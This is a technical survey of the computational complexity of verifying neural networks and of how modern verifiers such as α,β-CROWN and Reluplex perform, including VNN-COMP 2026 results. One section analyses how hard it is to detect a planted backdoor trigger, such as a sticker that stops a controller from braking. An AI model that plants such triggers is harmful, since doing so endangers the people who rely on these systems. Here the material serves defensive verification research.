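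Adding small random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification tractable, unless NP is contained in BPP. Soltanalian considers networks with weights between −1 and 1 and adds noise of typical size 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over this noise, whatever the original network, then NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time method answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the method and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes. Most theorists expect BPP to equal P, so NP being contained in BPP would be about as surprising as P = NP.

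The proof relies on the gap version of 3-SAT. With 600 conditions, the largest output is either 200 or at most 180, so a safety limit of 190 leaves a margin of 10 on each side. The noise affects up to 8,404 numbers in the network, but on average their combined effect on any output is at most about 5, and the chance that it changes the correct answer is below e^−75. So one could solve the gap problem by translating the formula into a network, adding noise, and running the verifier with a time limit. With ordinary 3-SAT, the margin would be only 1/6, and the noise would far exceed it.

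The difficulty of the hard cases therefore doesn't come from delicate coincidences among the weights, though trained networks could still be easier to verify for some other reason.

### Rounded arithmetic

Deployed networks compute with rounded numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying them is still NP-complete when the specification is linear. The translation from 3-SAT needs only the numbers 0, ½ and 1 and sums no larger than the number of conditions, and rounding doesn't change these if the number format is large enough. A counterexample is still a short proof of failure, because it has a fixed number of bits.

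Rounding makes a network's output move in small jumps even within one activation pattern, so a linear program can no longer check the pattern exactly. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that verifiers for rounded networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead. This is optimistic, since two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in how hard they are in practice.

Some readers had believed that rounding makes the problem much harder, because a 2021 paper by Henzinger and others proved a version of it PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more. Alsmann and colleagues trace the extra hardness to two assumptions that have to hold together:

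- The specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs.
- The word length is part of the problem and appears there as an ordinary number.

The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but allows inputs of a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem description. Under both assumptions, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, and also for floating-point numbers if the size of the exponent is fixed. For a network already rounded to a particular format, such as 16 or 32 bits, the problem remains NP-complete even with bit-level specifications.

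### Smooth activations and transformers

Replacing ReLU with another function built from straight pieces, such as a step function, keeps the search for an unsafe input in NP. Curved functions can take it out of NP. Suppose that the units can square their inputs. Since

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²],

the network can then multiply, and so it can express any system of polynomial equations.

The corresponding class is ∃ℝ, the "existential theory of the reals". Its problems ask whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. Like NP problems, they ask whether a solution exists, but the unknowns are real numbers and the constraints may multiply them together. For example, the equations ab = 1 and a = 2b have the positive solution b = 1/√2, which no finite string of digits expresses exactly, so a solution may not work as a short proof. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most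 theorists expect it to be larger.

Wurm reports that finding an unsafe input is ∃ℝ-hard for every non-linear polynomial activation and for the common S-shaped ones. This gives engineers who want complete verification a reason to prefer ReLU.

Alsmann and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain ordinary feed-forward networks. A transformer whose attention layers contribute nothing can behave like its feed-forward part, so verifying transformers in general is NP-hard when that part uses ReLU. Attention also multiplies computed quantities together and uses exponentials, so fixing which ReLUs are active does not make a transformer linear.

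### One trigger for every input

So far the question has been whether an unsafe input exists. Wurm studies other questions and finds that, for ReLU networks, the difficulty of verification depends mainly on how often the question switches between "there exists" and "for all".

Adding more quantifiers of the same kind makes little difference to the complexity of verification. For example, a controller may be required never to lower its braking command when the speed rises and the distance stays the same. This requirement compares two readings, so it has the form "for all x and all x′", but checking it is still coNP-complete, like checking an ordinary safety limit.

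A hidden trigger is different. Suppose that someone has trained a camera-based controller so that a certain sticker always stops it from braking. To find out whether such a sticker is possible, one has to ask:

**Does there exist a pattern τ such that, for all images x, the controller does not brake when x contains τ?**

Problems of the form "there exists a short τ such that, for all short x, a quick check succeeds" make up the class Σ₂P. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists expect it to be larger than either. Checking that a proposed trigger works on every image is itself a verification problem, so the trigger is not a short proof in the NP sense.

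Wurm proves that detecting triggers is Σ₂P-complete if each pixel of the sticker takes one of finitely many values. In the proof, the sticker sets some variables of a logical formula and the rest of the image sets the others. The sticker works as a trigger exactly when the values it sets make the formula unsatisfiable.

Even with a verifier that answered every ordinary safety question instantly and correctly, no method that calls it only polynomially many times could detect triggers in every case, unless Σ₂P collapses to a lower class. Checking every possible sticker is feasible if the sticker is tiny. A single greyscale pixel in a known position takes 256 ordinary verifications, but a three-by-three patch takes 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹.

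If the sticker may contain any real number, nobody knows whether the problem is still Σ₂P-hard. Wurm's translation fails in that case because the value ½ makes a variable neither true nor false. Wurm suggests that searching over continuous values may be part of the reason some detection programs report triggers that nobody planted.

### Weights that may vary

Memory faults, radiation and imprecise analogue chips all change a network's weights. Deciding whether some permitted change of the weights, together with some input, leads to an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete, even for purely linear networks, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed. The only difference from verification with fixed weights is a second "there exists", which ranges over the weight changes.

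The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights. If the number 1 passes through a connection with weight a and then one with weight b, the result is ab. A linear program can't handle this product when both weights are unknown. Wurm proves that equations of the form a + b = c and ab = 1 are enough to make the problem ∃ℝ-complete. The result holds with tighter tolerances, even if the permitted changes shrink as any fixed power of the number of weights.

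The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places. This is normal in image-processing networks, which apply the same stored weights across the whole image. The complexity is unknown for networks that use each weight only once, and for a fault in a single weight.

Soltanalian's noise also changes the weights, but they are randomly fixed before verification starts, so the verifier checks an ordinary network. Here the verifier has to consider every permitted combination of weights.

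### The classes side by side

Unless stated otherwise, every row in this table is about whether an unsafe input exists for a ReLU network with exact arithmetic and a linear specification.

| Restriction or change | Complexity | Reason, or price |
|---|---|---|
| Purely linear network | P | One linear program, but no ability to switch behaviour |
| Width 1 | P | The command depends on a single score and moves in one direction |
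| Fixed number of inputs and hidden layers | P, with a power that grows with both | Few linear pieces; excludes camera images |
| Fixed number of ReLU units | P | One linear program per pattern; mostly linear processing |
| Convex network, lower limit on the output | P | One linear program; the command can't level off after rising |
| Convex network, upper limit on the output | NP-complete | Max-Cut reduces to it |
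| One hidden layer, many inputs | NP-complete | 3-SAT reduces to it |
| Width 4, one input, any depth | NP-complete | One number carries all the variables |
| Estimating the largest output to within 5% | NP-hard | Gap version of 3-SAT |
| Random noise of size 2^−11 on every weight | No polynomial average time unless NP is in BPP | The gap is larger than the effect of the noise |
| Network already rounded to a given format | NP-complete | A counterexample is still short |
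| Fixed-point arithmetic, bit-level specification, word length part of the problem | PSPACE-complete | Counterexamples can be exponentially long |
| Polynomial or S-shaped activations | ∃ℝ-hard | The network can express polynomial equations |
| Does one trigger work on every input? (finite list of values) | Σ₂P-complete | "There exists" followed by "for all" |
| Can permitted weight changes cause a failure? (even in linear networks) | ∃ℝ-complete | Unknown weights multiply one another |

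## How much time the hardest cases need

NP-completeness rules out polynomial-time verification only if P and NP differ. Even then, the hardest cases could need anything from slightly more than polynomial time to exponential time.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, when Eurasia Review noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute lists it as unsolved. Basu and Sabin (2026) also treated it as unsolved on 28 November in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle it, because a program that answers a yes-or-no question can do more with its bits than add and multiply. If P did equal NP, even hidden triggers could be detected in polynomial time.

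A problem can be NP-complete without needing exponential time. For example, 3-SAT stays NP-complete if every formula with a total of t variables and conditions must be followed by t² blank characters, because adding the blanks takes only polynomial time. The input length L is then at least t², so trying every true-or-false assignment takes at most about 2^√L steps. An exponential lower bound therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

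### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

For 27 years that assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH allowed methods faster than brute force. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, which solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 1.618^n steps, or 2^(0.69n). For 100 variables that is about 10^21 steps, compared with 10^30 for brute force. According to ETH, better algorithms might lower the 0.69 in the exponent, but they could never bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

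ETH also implies exponential lower bounds for other problems, if translating 3-SAT into them increases the size by at most a constant factor. The translation into a ReLU network meets this condition. Under ETH, verifying some networks of size s would therefore take at least 2^(δs) steps, for some fixed δ above zero.

OpenAI's model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and published it on 26 October as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic's model independently refuted ETH in *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*, and NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published Lean versions. Root.cz's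 *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but still refutes ETH.

Simpler proofs followed. Kintali posted one on the day of OpenAI's announcement. In November, Mazor and Pass gave an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

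Both companies' algorithms count the solutions of a formula instead of searching for one. Counting is easy when the variables split into groups with no condition connecting them, because one can count each group's solutions and multiply the counts. Two groups of 50 variables require only 2 × 2^50 trials, compared with 2^100 for all the variables together. The variables of a hard formula do not split this way.

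Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one way around this with a tiny example. The formula

(X₁ or X₂) and (X₂ or X₃)

has five solutions, and X₂ connects its two conditions. For each choice of values, score a condition 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and multiply the two scores. Adding the products over all eight choices gives the number of solutions. Now replace x₂ in the second condition by (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number. At T = 0 nothing has changed. At T = 1 the second condition mentions only X₃, so the formula separates into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. As T varies, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. Its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to extend the line back to T = 0 and recover the correct count, 5.

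For a large formula the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm has to compute the curve and its rates of change at several values of T where the formula nearly separates. The rates of change take a long time to compute because they involve the broken connections again. OpenAI's construction balances this time against the time needed to count within each group and to handle the connections that remain.

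Anthropic's algorithm, like the sharpest version of OpenAI's, combines tables of numbers instead. Each pair of tables shares some bits, and the running time is 2^(cs), where s is the number of shared bits and c is how much each one adds to the exponent. Each level of the method squares the number of tables and divides c by about √2. Squaring the number of tables doubles its logarithm, so c falls roughly as 1 divided by the square root of that logarithm. This gives the √log n in the running time 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

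### The size at which the gain begins

The O in that expression stands for an unstated constant C, so the running time is at most

2^(C · n · ln ln n / √ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose C were 1. For a million variables, the exponent would fall from 1,000,000 to about 706,000. The 1985 algorithm already does slightly better, with an exponent of about 694,000.

The larger the constant C, the more variables a formula needs before the general bound beats brute force. Dias and Lima calculate that it needs more than about 10^32 variables if C is 2, 10^126 if C is 3, and 10^3517 if C is 10. They also trace the actual constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas of bounded density, which have at most some fixed number of conditions per variable. The guaranteed running time stays above 2^n until the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.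 No computer could store a formula that large, so the proof guarantees no gain at any usable size.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* reaches a similar result for general formulas. It estimates that Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier methods at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10^9) after several improvements.

An algorithm may run faster than its proof guarantees, and later proofs may have smaller constants. For algorithms of Anthropic's type, though, the limit of about 2^6000 variables mentioned earlier applies whatever the constants are.

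### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. Under SH, for every fixed ε above zero, no method decides every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where a formula is a list of conditions, each on any number of variables. Brunner and colleagues prove that restricting each condition to three variables gives an equivalent hypothesis, as does measuring a formula by its number of variables instead of its length.

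Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that SH excludes an exponent such as L^0.99 but allows L/log L. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because they divide the exponent by roughly √log n, which grows more slowly than any positive power of n. For example, when n is 10^1000, √ln n is about 48, while n^0.01 is 10^10.

The main evidence for SH is that nobody has found a method that violates it, but the same was true of ETH until October. *Lowered crossover points* adds limited support by proving that one class of algorithms similar to Anthropic's can never save a fixed power in the exponent, though other algorithms might. Brunner and colleagues suggest that if SH fails, the lowest possible power of L in the exponent might be less than 1 but still above zero.

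### A lower bound for verification

Brunner and colleagues do not list a bound for network verification, but one follows from their transfer theorem. Suppose a polynomial-time translation turns every 3-SAT formula with t variables and conditions into a case of another problem, of size at most about t^b. Then, under SH, no method solves that problem in 2^(s^(1/b − ε)) steps, where s is the size of the case and ε is any fixed number above zero. A larger b gives a weaker bound. For example, b is 2 for the standard translation into 3-SAT formulas whose variables and conditions can be drawn on a page without crossing lines, so the theorem only excludes exponents well below √s.

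For verification, b is 1. Soltanalian's translation uses four ReLU units for each condition. Together they have 14 weights and added constants, ten on the way into the units and four on the way out. The specification adds two limits for each variable and one limit on the output. If s counts all these numbers, it is at most 15t. The derivation therefore gives:

**Under SH, no method verifies all ReLU networks of size s in 2^(s^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero.**

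If some verifier needed only 2^(s^0.9) steps, it would decide every 3-SAT formula in at most 2^((15t)^0.9) steps, which is about 2^(11.4 · t^0.9). For large t this is less than 2^(t^0.95), and SH rules out an algorithm that fast.

The count includes only nonzero weights. A file that also stored the zeros could grow like t², and a bound in terms of its size would be much weaker. But the transfer theorem also works when size is measured by the number of ReLU units, k. Under SH, no method can verify every network within 2^(k^(1−ε)) steps times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. The obvious method solves up to 2^k linear programs, one for each activation pattern, and SH rules out lowering that exponent from k to k^0.99 for every network.

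Under SH, estimating a network's largest output to within some fixed percentage is about as hard as finding it exactly. Brunner and colleagues show that, under the same assumption, it takes nearly exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every choice violates at least some fixed fraction of the conditions. When the two kinds of formula are translated into networks, their largest outputs differ by at least the same fraction. The percentage may be much smaller than the 5 per cent in the earlier NP-hardness result.

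The following table shows which assumption rules out each running time for verifying all networks of size s.

| Running time | Steps when s = 1,000,000 | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 2^60 | P ≠ NP |
| s^(log₂ s) | 2^397 | SH |
| 2^√s | 2^1,000 | SH |
| 2^(s^0.9) | 2^251,000 | SH |
| 2^(s ln ln s / √ln s) | 2^706,000 | ETH, now refuted |

The step counts only illustrate how far apart these running times are. The lower bounds imply that any method must exceed the stated time on some arbitrarily large networks, but they don't imply this for networks with a million weights. In the example with 2^(s^0.9), the contradiction with 2^(t^0.95) appears only when t exceeds about 10^21. SH could be true even if a verifier were fast on every network anyone will ever build.

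### A bound that relied on ETH

Froese and colleagues concluded from ETH that no method verifies networks with d inputs in F(d) · s^o(d) steps, where F can be any computable function and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. Their result based on W[1] still stands, but it does not rule out an exponent of √d.

SH does not restore the ETH-based conclusion by the usual route, because it does not distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. A newer hypothesis, proposed by Szeider, does restore it. It concerns a problem that Molter describes, called k×k Clique: given a graph whose points form a grid with k rows and k columns, find one point in each row so that all k points are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log₂ k). Szeider's hypothesis is that no method can lower this exponent by more than a constant factor. Szeider showed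 that this rules out F(k) · n^o(k) time for finding k mutually linked points in any graph with n points.

This is enough to recover the bound for networks. Making k copies of the graph, one for each colour, turns the search for k linked points into the coloured version of the problem that Froese and colleagues start from. Their translation then produces a network with exactly k inputs, so neither step changes k. Under Szeider's hypothesis, F(d) · s^o(d) time is again impossible, even with one hidden layer. But researchers proposed this hypothesis only after ETH had failed, to preserve bounds of this kind, so they have had little time to try to refute it.

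The other hardness results in the previous section rest on assumptions such as P ≠ NP rather than ETH, so the refutation does not affect those results.

### Using the new algorithms to verify networks

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would speed up verification if one could translate networks into formulas that are not much larger than the networks. The standard method describes the verification question as a circuit of logic gates, then introduces a new variable for each gate. For a gate whose output z is "x or y", three conditions force z to have the right value: (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z). The formula is therefore about as large as the circuit, so its size depends on how many gates the network's arithmetic requires.

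With exact arithmetic, the circuit may be too large. An unsafe network always has an unsafe input of moderate length, but the general bound allows each of the input's d numbers to have roughly d times as many digits as the weights. The input alone could then take on the order of d² bits. The new algorithms divide the exponent only by about √log n, so even a small increase in the number of variables cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in graph problems whose solutions have to be connected. Their natural encoding uses about n log n variables for a graph with n points, which is already too many for a subexponential algorithm. So the usual translation does not show that exact verification is possible in subexponential time, although some other method might.

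If a network is already rounded to a fixed number format, such as 16 bits, each weight needs only a fixed number of gates, so the formula grows linearly with the number of weights. The new algorithms can therefore verify a rounded network with s weights in 2^O(s log log s / √log s) steps. They could also count its unsafe inputs exactly, because each input determines the values of all the gates.

This is an asymptotic improvement for sparse networks, in which the number of weights is close to the number of inputs or units, but most trained networks have far more weights. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Rounding such a network to 16 bits, with about 250 gates per multiplication, would give a formula with more than three million variables. Even with C = 1, the new bound would be above 2^2,000,000 steps.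 Checking every activation pattern takes at most 2^300 linear programs, and trying every input takes 2^80 runs of the network.

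## How verification programs work and how large a network they can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled every standard question about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The programs compute bounds that hold for many activation patterns at once and examine separate cases only where the bounds are too loose, so none of them works through all 2^80 inputs or 2^300 activation patterns.

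### Bounding one output

Consider the network

y = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|,

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and any output above 3 is unsafe. Write s for x₁ + x₂ and t for x₁ − x₂. Since |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s), four ReLU units compute the output:

y = max(0, s) + max(0, −s) + max(0, t) + max(0, −t).

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Both s and t lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 8. This takes little more computation than running the network, but 8 is above the limit of 3, so the method can't determine whether y ever exceeds the limit. The bound is loose because the method ignores the fact that max(0, s) and max(0, −s) can never both be 2. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov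 and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that this kind of looseness can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose that the weighted sum z entering a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The unit's output r then satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the three together enclose a triangle. In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is 1 + z/2. This gives

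max(0, s) ≤ 1 + s/2 and max(0, −s) ≤ 1 − s/2.

The two terms in s cancel when we add these, so |s| is at most 2. The same holds for |t|, so y is at most 4, which is half the interval bound but still above 3.

Splitting on the signs of s and t settles the question, because y is linear in each of the four cases:

- If s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0, then y = s + t = 2x₁.
- If s ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0, then y = s − t = 2x₂.
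- If s ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0, then y = −s + t = −2x₂.
- If s ≤ 0 and t ≤ 0, then y = −s − t = −2x₁.

None of these exceeds 2, so the network is safe. The output reaches 2, for example, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Splitting on s alone would not have helped, because with s ≥ 0 the relaxation gives y ≤ s + 2, which still allows y = 4.

### The limit on relaxing one unit at a time

Choosing different lines can't improve the bound of 4. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 every weighted sum is 0, and the triangle allows each of the four units an output of 1, although the true outputs are 0. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so any convex relaxation that treats the units separately must also allow these outputs. Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in 2019.

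Multi-neuron relaxations get past the barrier by bounding several units together. In the example, s and t can't both be 2, because |s| + |t| never exceeds 2. The possible pairs (s, t) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and on this diamond

max(0, s) + max(0, t) ≤ 1 + (s + t)/2.

The two sides are equal at all four corners. The left side is convex and the right is linear, so the left can't exceed the right anywhere between the corners. By the same argument, max(0, −s) + max(0, −t) is at most 1 − (s + t)/2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, without splitting.

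The result depends on which units are grouped. Pairing max(0, s) with max(0, −s) gives 2 for each pair, for a total of 4 again. A network with 300 units has 44,850 possible pairs and far more larger groups, so a verifier can use only some of them. Describing all the units jointly would give an exact answer, but computing that description is as hard as verification itself. Multi-neuron methods therefore reduce splitting but don't eliminate the need for it.

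### How many cases remain

Suppose a larger network contains ten copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, and adds up their outputs. Splitting on all 20 signs gives 2^20, or about a million, cases. The true maximum of the sum is 20. The triangle relaxation bounds a copy's output by 2 if both of its signs are fixed and by 4 otherwise, so its bound on the sum is 40 − 2j when a verifier has fixed both signs in j copies.

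The number of cases depends on where the safety limit lies:

| Outputs are unsafe above | Copies to split | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 21 | 10 | 1,048,576 |

Every row uses the same network. A wide safety margin lets the verifier stop early, while a narrow one makes it check nearly every combination. Tighter bounds also let it stop earlier, and with the two-unit relaxation from the previous example it would not need to split in any row. The verifier could also check the ten copies separately, for a total of 40 cases, but this is rarely possible in a trained network because the later layers combine the outputs of earlier units.

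This alternation of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the resulting tree of cases as growing exponentially and notes that verifiers depend heavily on heuristics to prune it. The verifier discards a case once the bound proves it safe, and stops if it finds a counterexample. The method is complete because the network is linear once every unit is fixed. Instead of fixing units, a verifier can split the input range into smaller boxes, which works well for controllers with few sensor values.

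### Three families of verifier

The Reluplex program by Katz and colleagues belongs to the first family, SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which combine a search over yes-or-no choices with a method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and at first allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough for the bounds to fix the rest.

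When Reluplex finds a contradiction, it can also undo several splits at once. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the conflict, it can undo the last three together. NeuralSAT, a later solver, goes further by recording each impossible combination of unit states as a new condition, as modern 3-SAT solvers do, so it never explores that combination again. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

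The second family translates the question into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, and r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. If a could take any value in between, the inequalities would describe the triangle again. With a restricted to 0 or 1, a general-purpose optimiser can do the search. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple questions about the collision-avoidance networks to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. It solved the three where it could avoid splitting in about a second each, and ran for four hours on each of the other five without finding an answer. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

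The third family uses branch and bound with linear bounds, and its best-known member is α,β-CROWN. Solving a linear program for every case is slow, so CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its bounding lines until only the inputs are left. The calculation that gave y ≤ 4 worked this way.

For a lower bound on the output, CROWN can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. Using slope 1 for max(0, s) and max(0, t) and slope 0 for the other two units gives y ≥ s + t = 2x₁, which is at least −2. If all four units have the same slope, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

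*Closing the Loop* points out that splitting adds information that plain substitution can't use. Suppose the bound for a later layer depends on the largest value of 3x₁ + x₂ in the half where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Over the whole square that value is 4. But in this half −(x₁ + x₂) is never negative, so adding it to the expression can't lower its value. The sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2, the correct maximum for that half. β-CROWN multiplies each such constraint by an adjustable number β and optimises the β values together with the slopes.

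All these steps are matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once. This speed has made the third family dominant. Ladner and colleagues report that the best entrants in 2026 were again GPU programs of this type. Programs also combine methods from different families. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. It also adds joint constraints on several units, and derives some of these constraints from cases it has already examined.

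### The collision-avoidance networks since 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, were a possible replacement for a table of more than two gigabytes that engineers worried would not fit in certified aircraft hardware. Each network takes inputs that include the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and it scores five advisories.

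One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits altogether, and ran out of time on the other four. A different property took 50 hours on a single network. Reluplex also failed to determine whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

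For another property, Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. These networks sometimes rated "clear of conflict" as the worst choice even though the other aircraft was far away. The specification was at fault, because the developers later judged this behaviour acceptable given that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

The 2026 competition used the same ten properties in 186 questions, each with a limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck settled all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 safe and found counterexamples to 47. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the questions. Part of the improvement comes from GPUs, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a change from hours to seconds.

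### What verifiers could and could not settle in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 programs and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Each program ran on one rented machine with at most one GPU, and most benchmarks had a total time limit of six hours or less.

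α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 networks safe for the given inputs and found 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Anthropic's coding program Claude Code.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Time per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
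| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
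| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | up to 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16, which has 138 million weights, but left 77 unresolved for transformers with about 70,000 weights. The size of the input set matters more. Some of the VGG16 questions allow changes to only one pixel, and a small change leaves most units firmly on or off. The collision-avoidance questions cover much larger regions, but with only five inputs. Verifiers can handle many inputs that vary slightly or a few that vary a lot, but have much more trouble when many inputs vary widely.

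α,β-CROWN left 209 questions open. All but two concern networks that process or generate images, and transformers account for more than a third. The transformers were already simplified versions, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The questions allowed each pixel to change by a single grey level. The products in their attention layers make the bounds looser. For the traffic signs, all 36 settled questions ended in counterexamples, and no program proved a single one safe.

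A program called ACT answered "safe" to all 200 transformer questions, but a wrong answer would probably go unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's total of 123 settled questions is therefore a better estimate of what verifiers can do with these networks.

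These percentages don't apply to randomly chosen questions. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the designers removed the images that CROWN could verify easily, which makes the results look worse. But most of the image questions cover only tiny changes to one picture, much less than a camera-based controller needs.

Simple methods are good at finding failures, while more sophisticated techniques such as splitting mainly help to prove that there are none. An entrant called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then computes α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved safety in only 544 cases, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

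The 3-SAT benchmark turns random formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four programs settled all 100 questions. This is compatible with the theorem, since random formulas of that size are also easy for ordinary 3-SAT solvers. Another benchmark concerns controllers directly. Its 12 questions are about control tasks with two to six state variables, and each covers every state in a bounded region. Three programs settled all 12.

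### Spreading the work over several GPUs

A verification program can use more GPUs by giving each one a share of the cases. *FocusBranch* (2026), which checks image classifiers against changes to a limited number of pixels, does this with four GPUs in its main runs. The gain is limited because, if every split doubles the number of cases, four GPUs allow only two more levels of splitting than one GPU in the same time, and a thousand allow only about ten.

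Memory also limits how large a network these programs can handle. A single hidden layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about four gigabytes for its weights, and the bounds need several times more. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing such a network between two GPUs.

In the first method, each GPU stores and computes half of a layer, which reduced the memory needed per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But for deeper networks the method has to use interval bounds in the intermediate layers, and the bounds quickly get looser from layer to layer. In a six-layer network for recognising digits, one bound was still sound but was off by 792, which made it useless.

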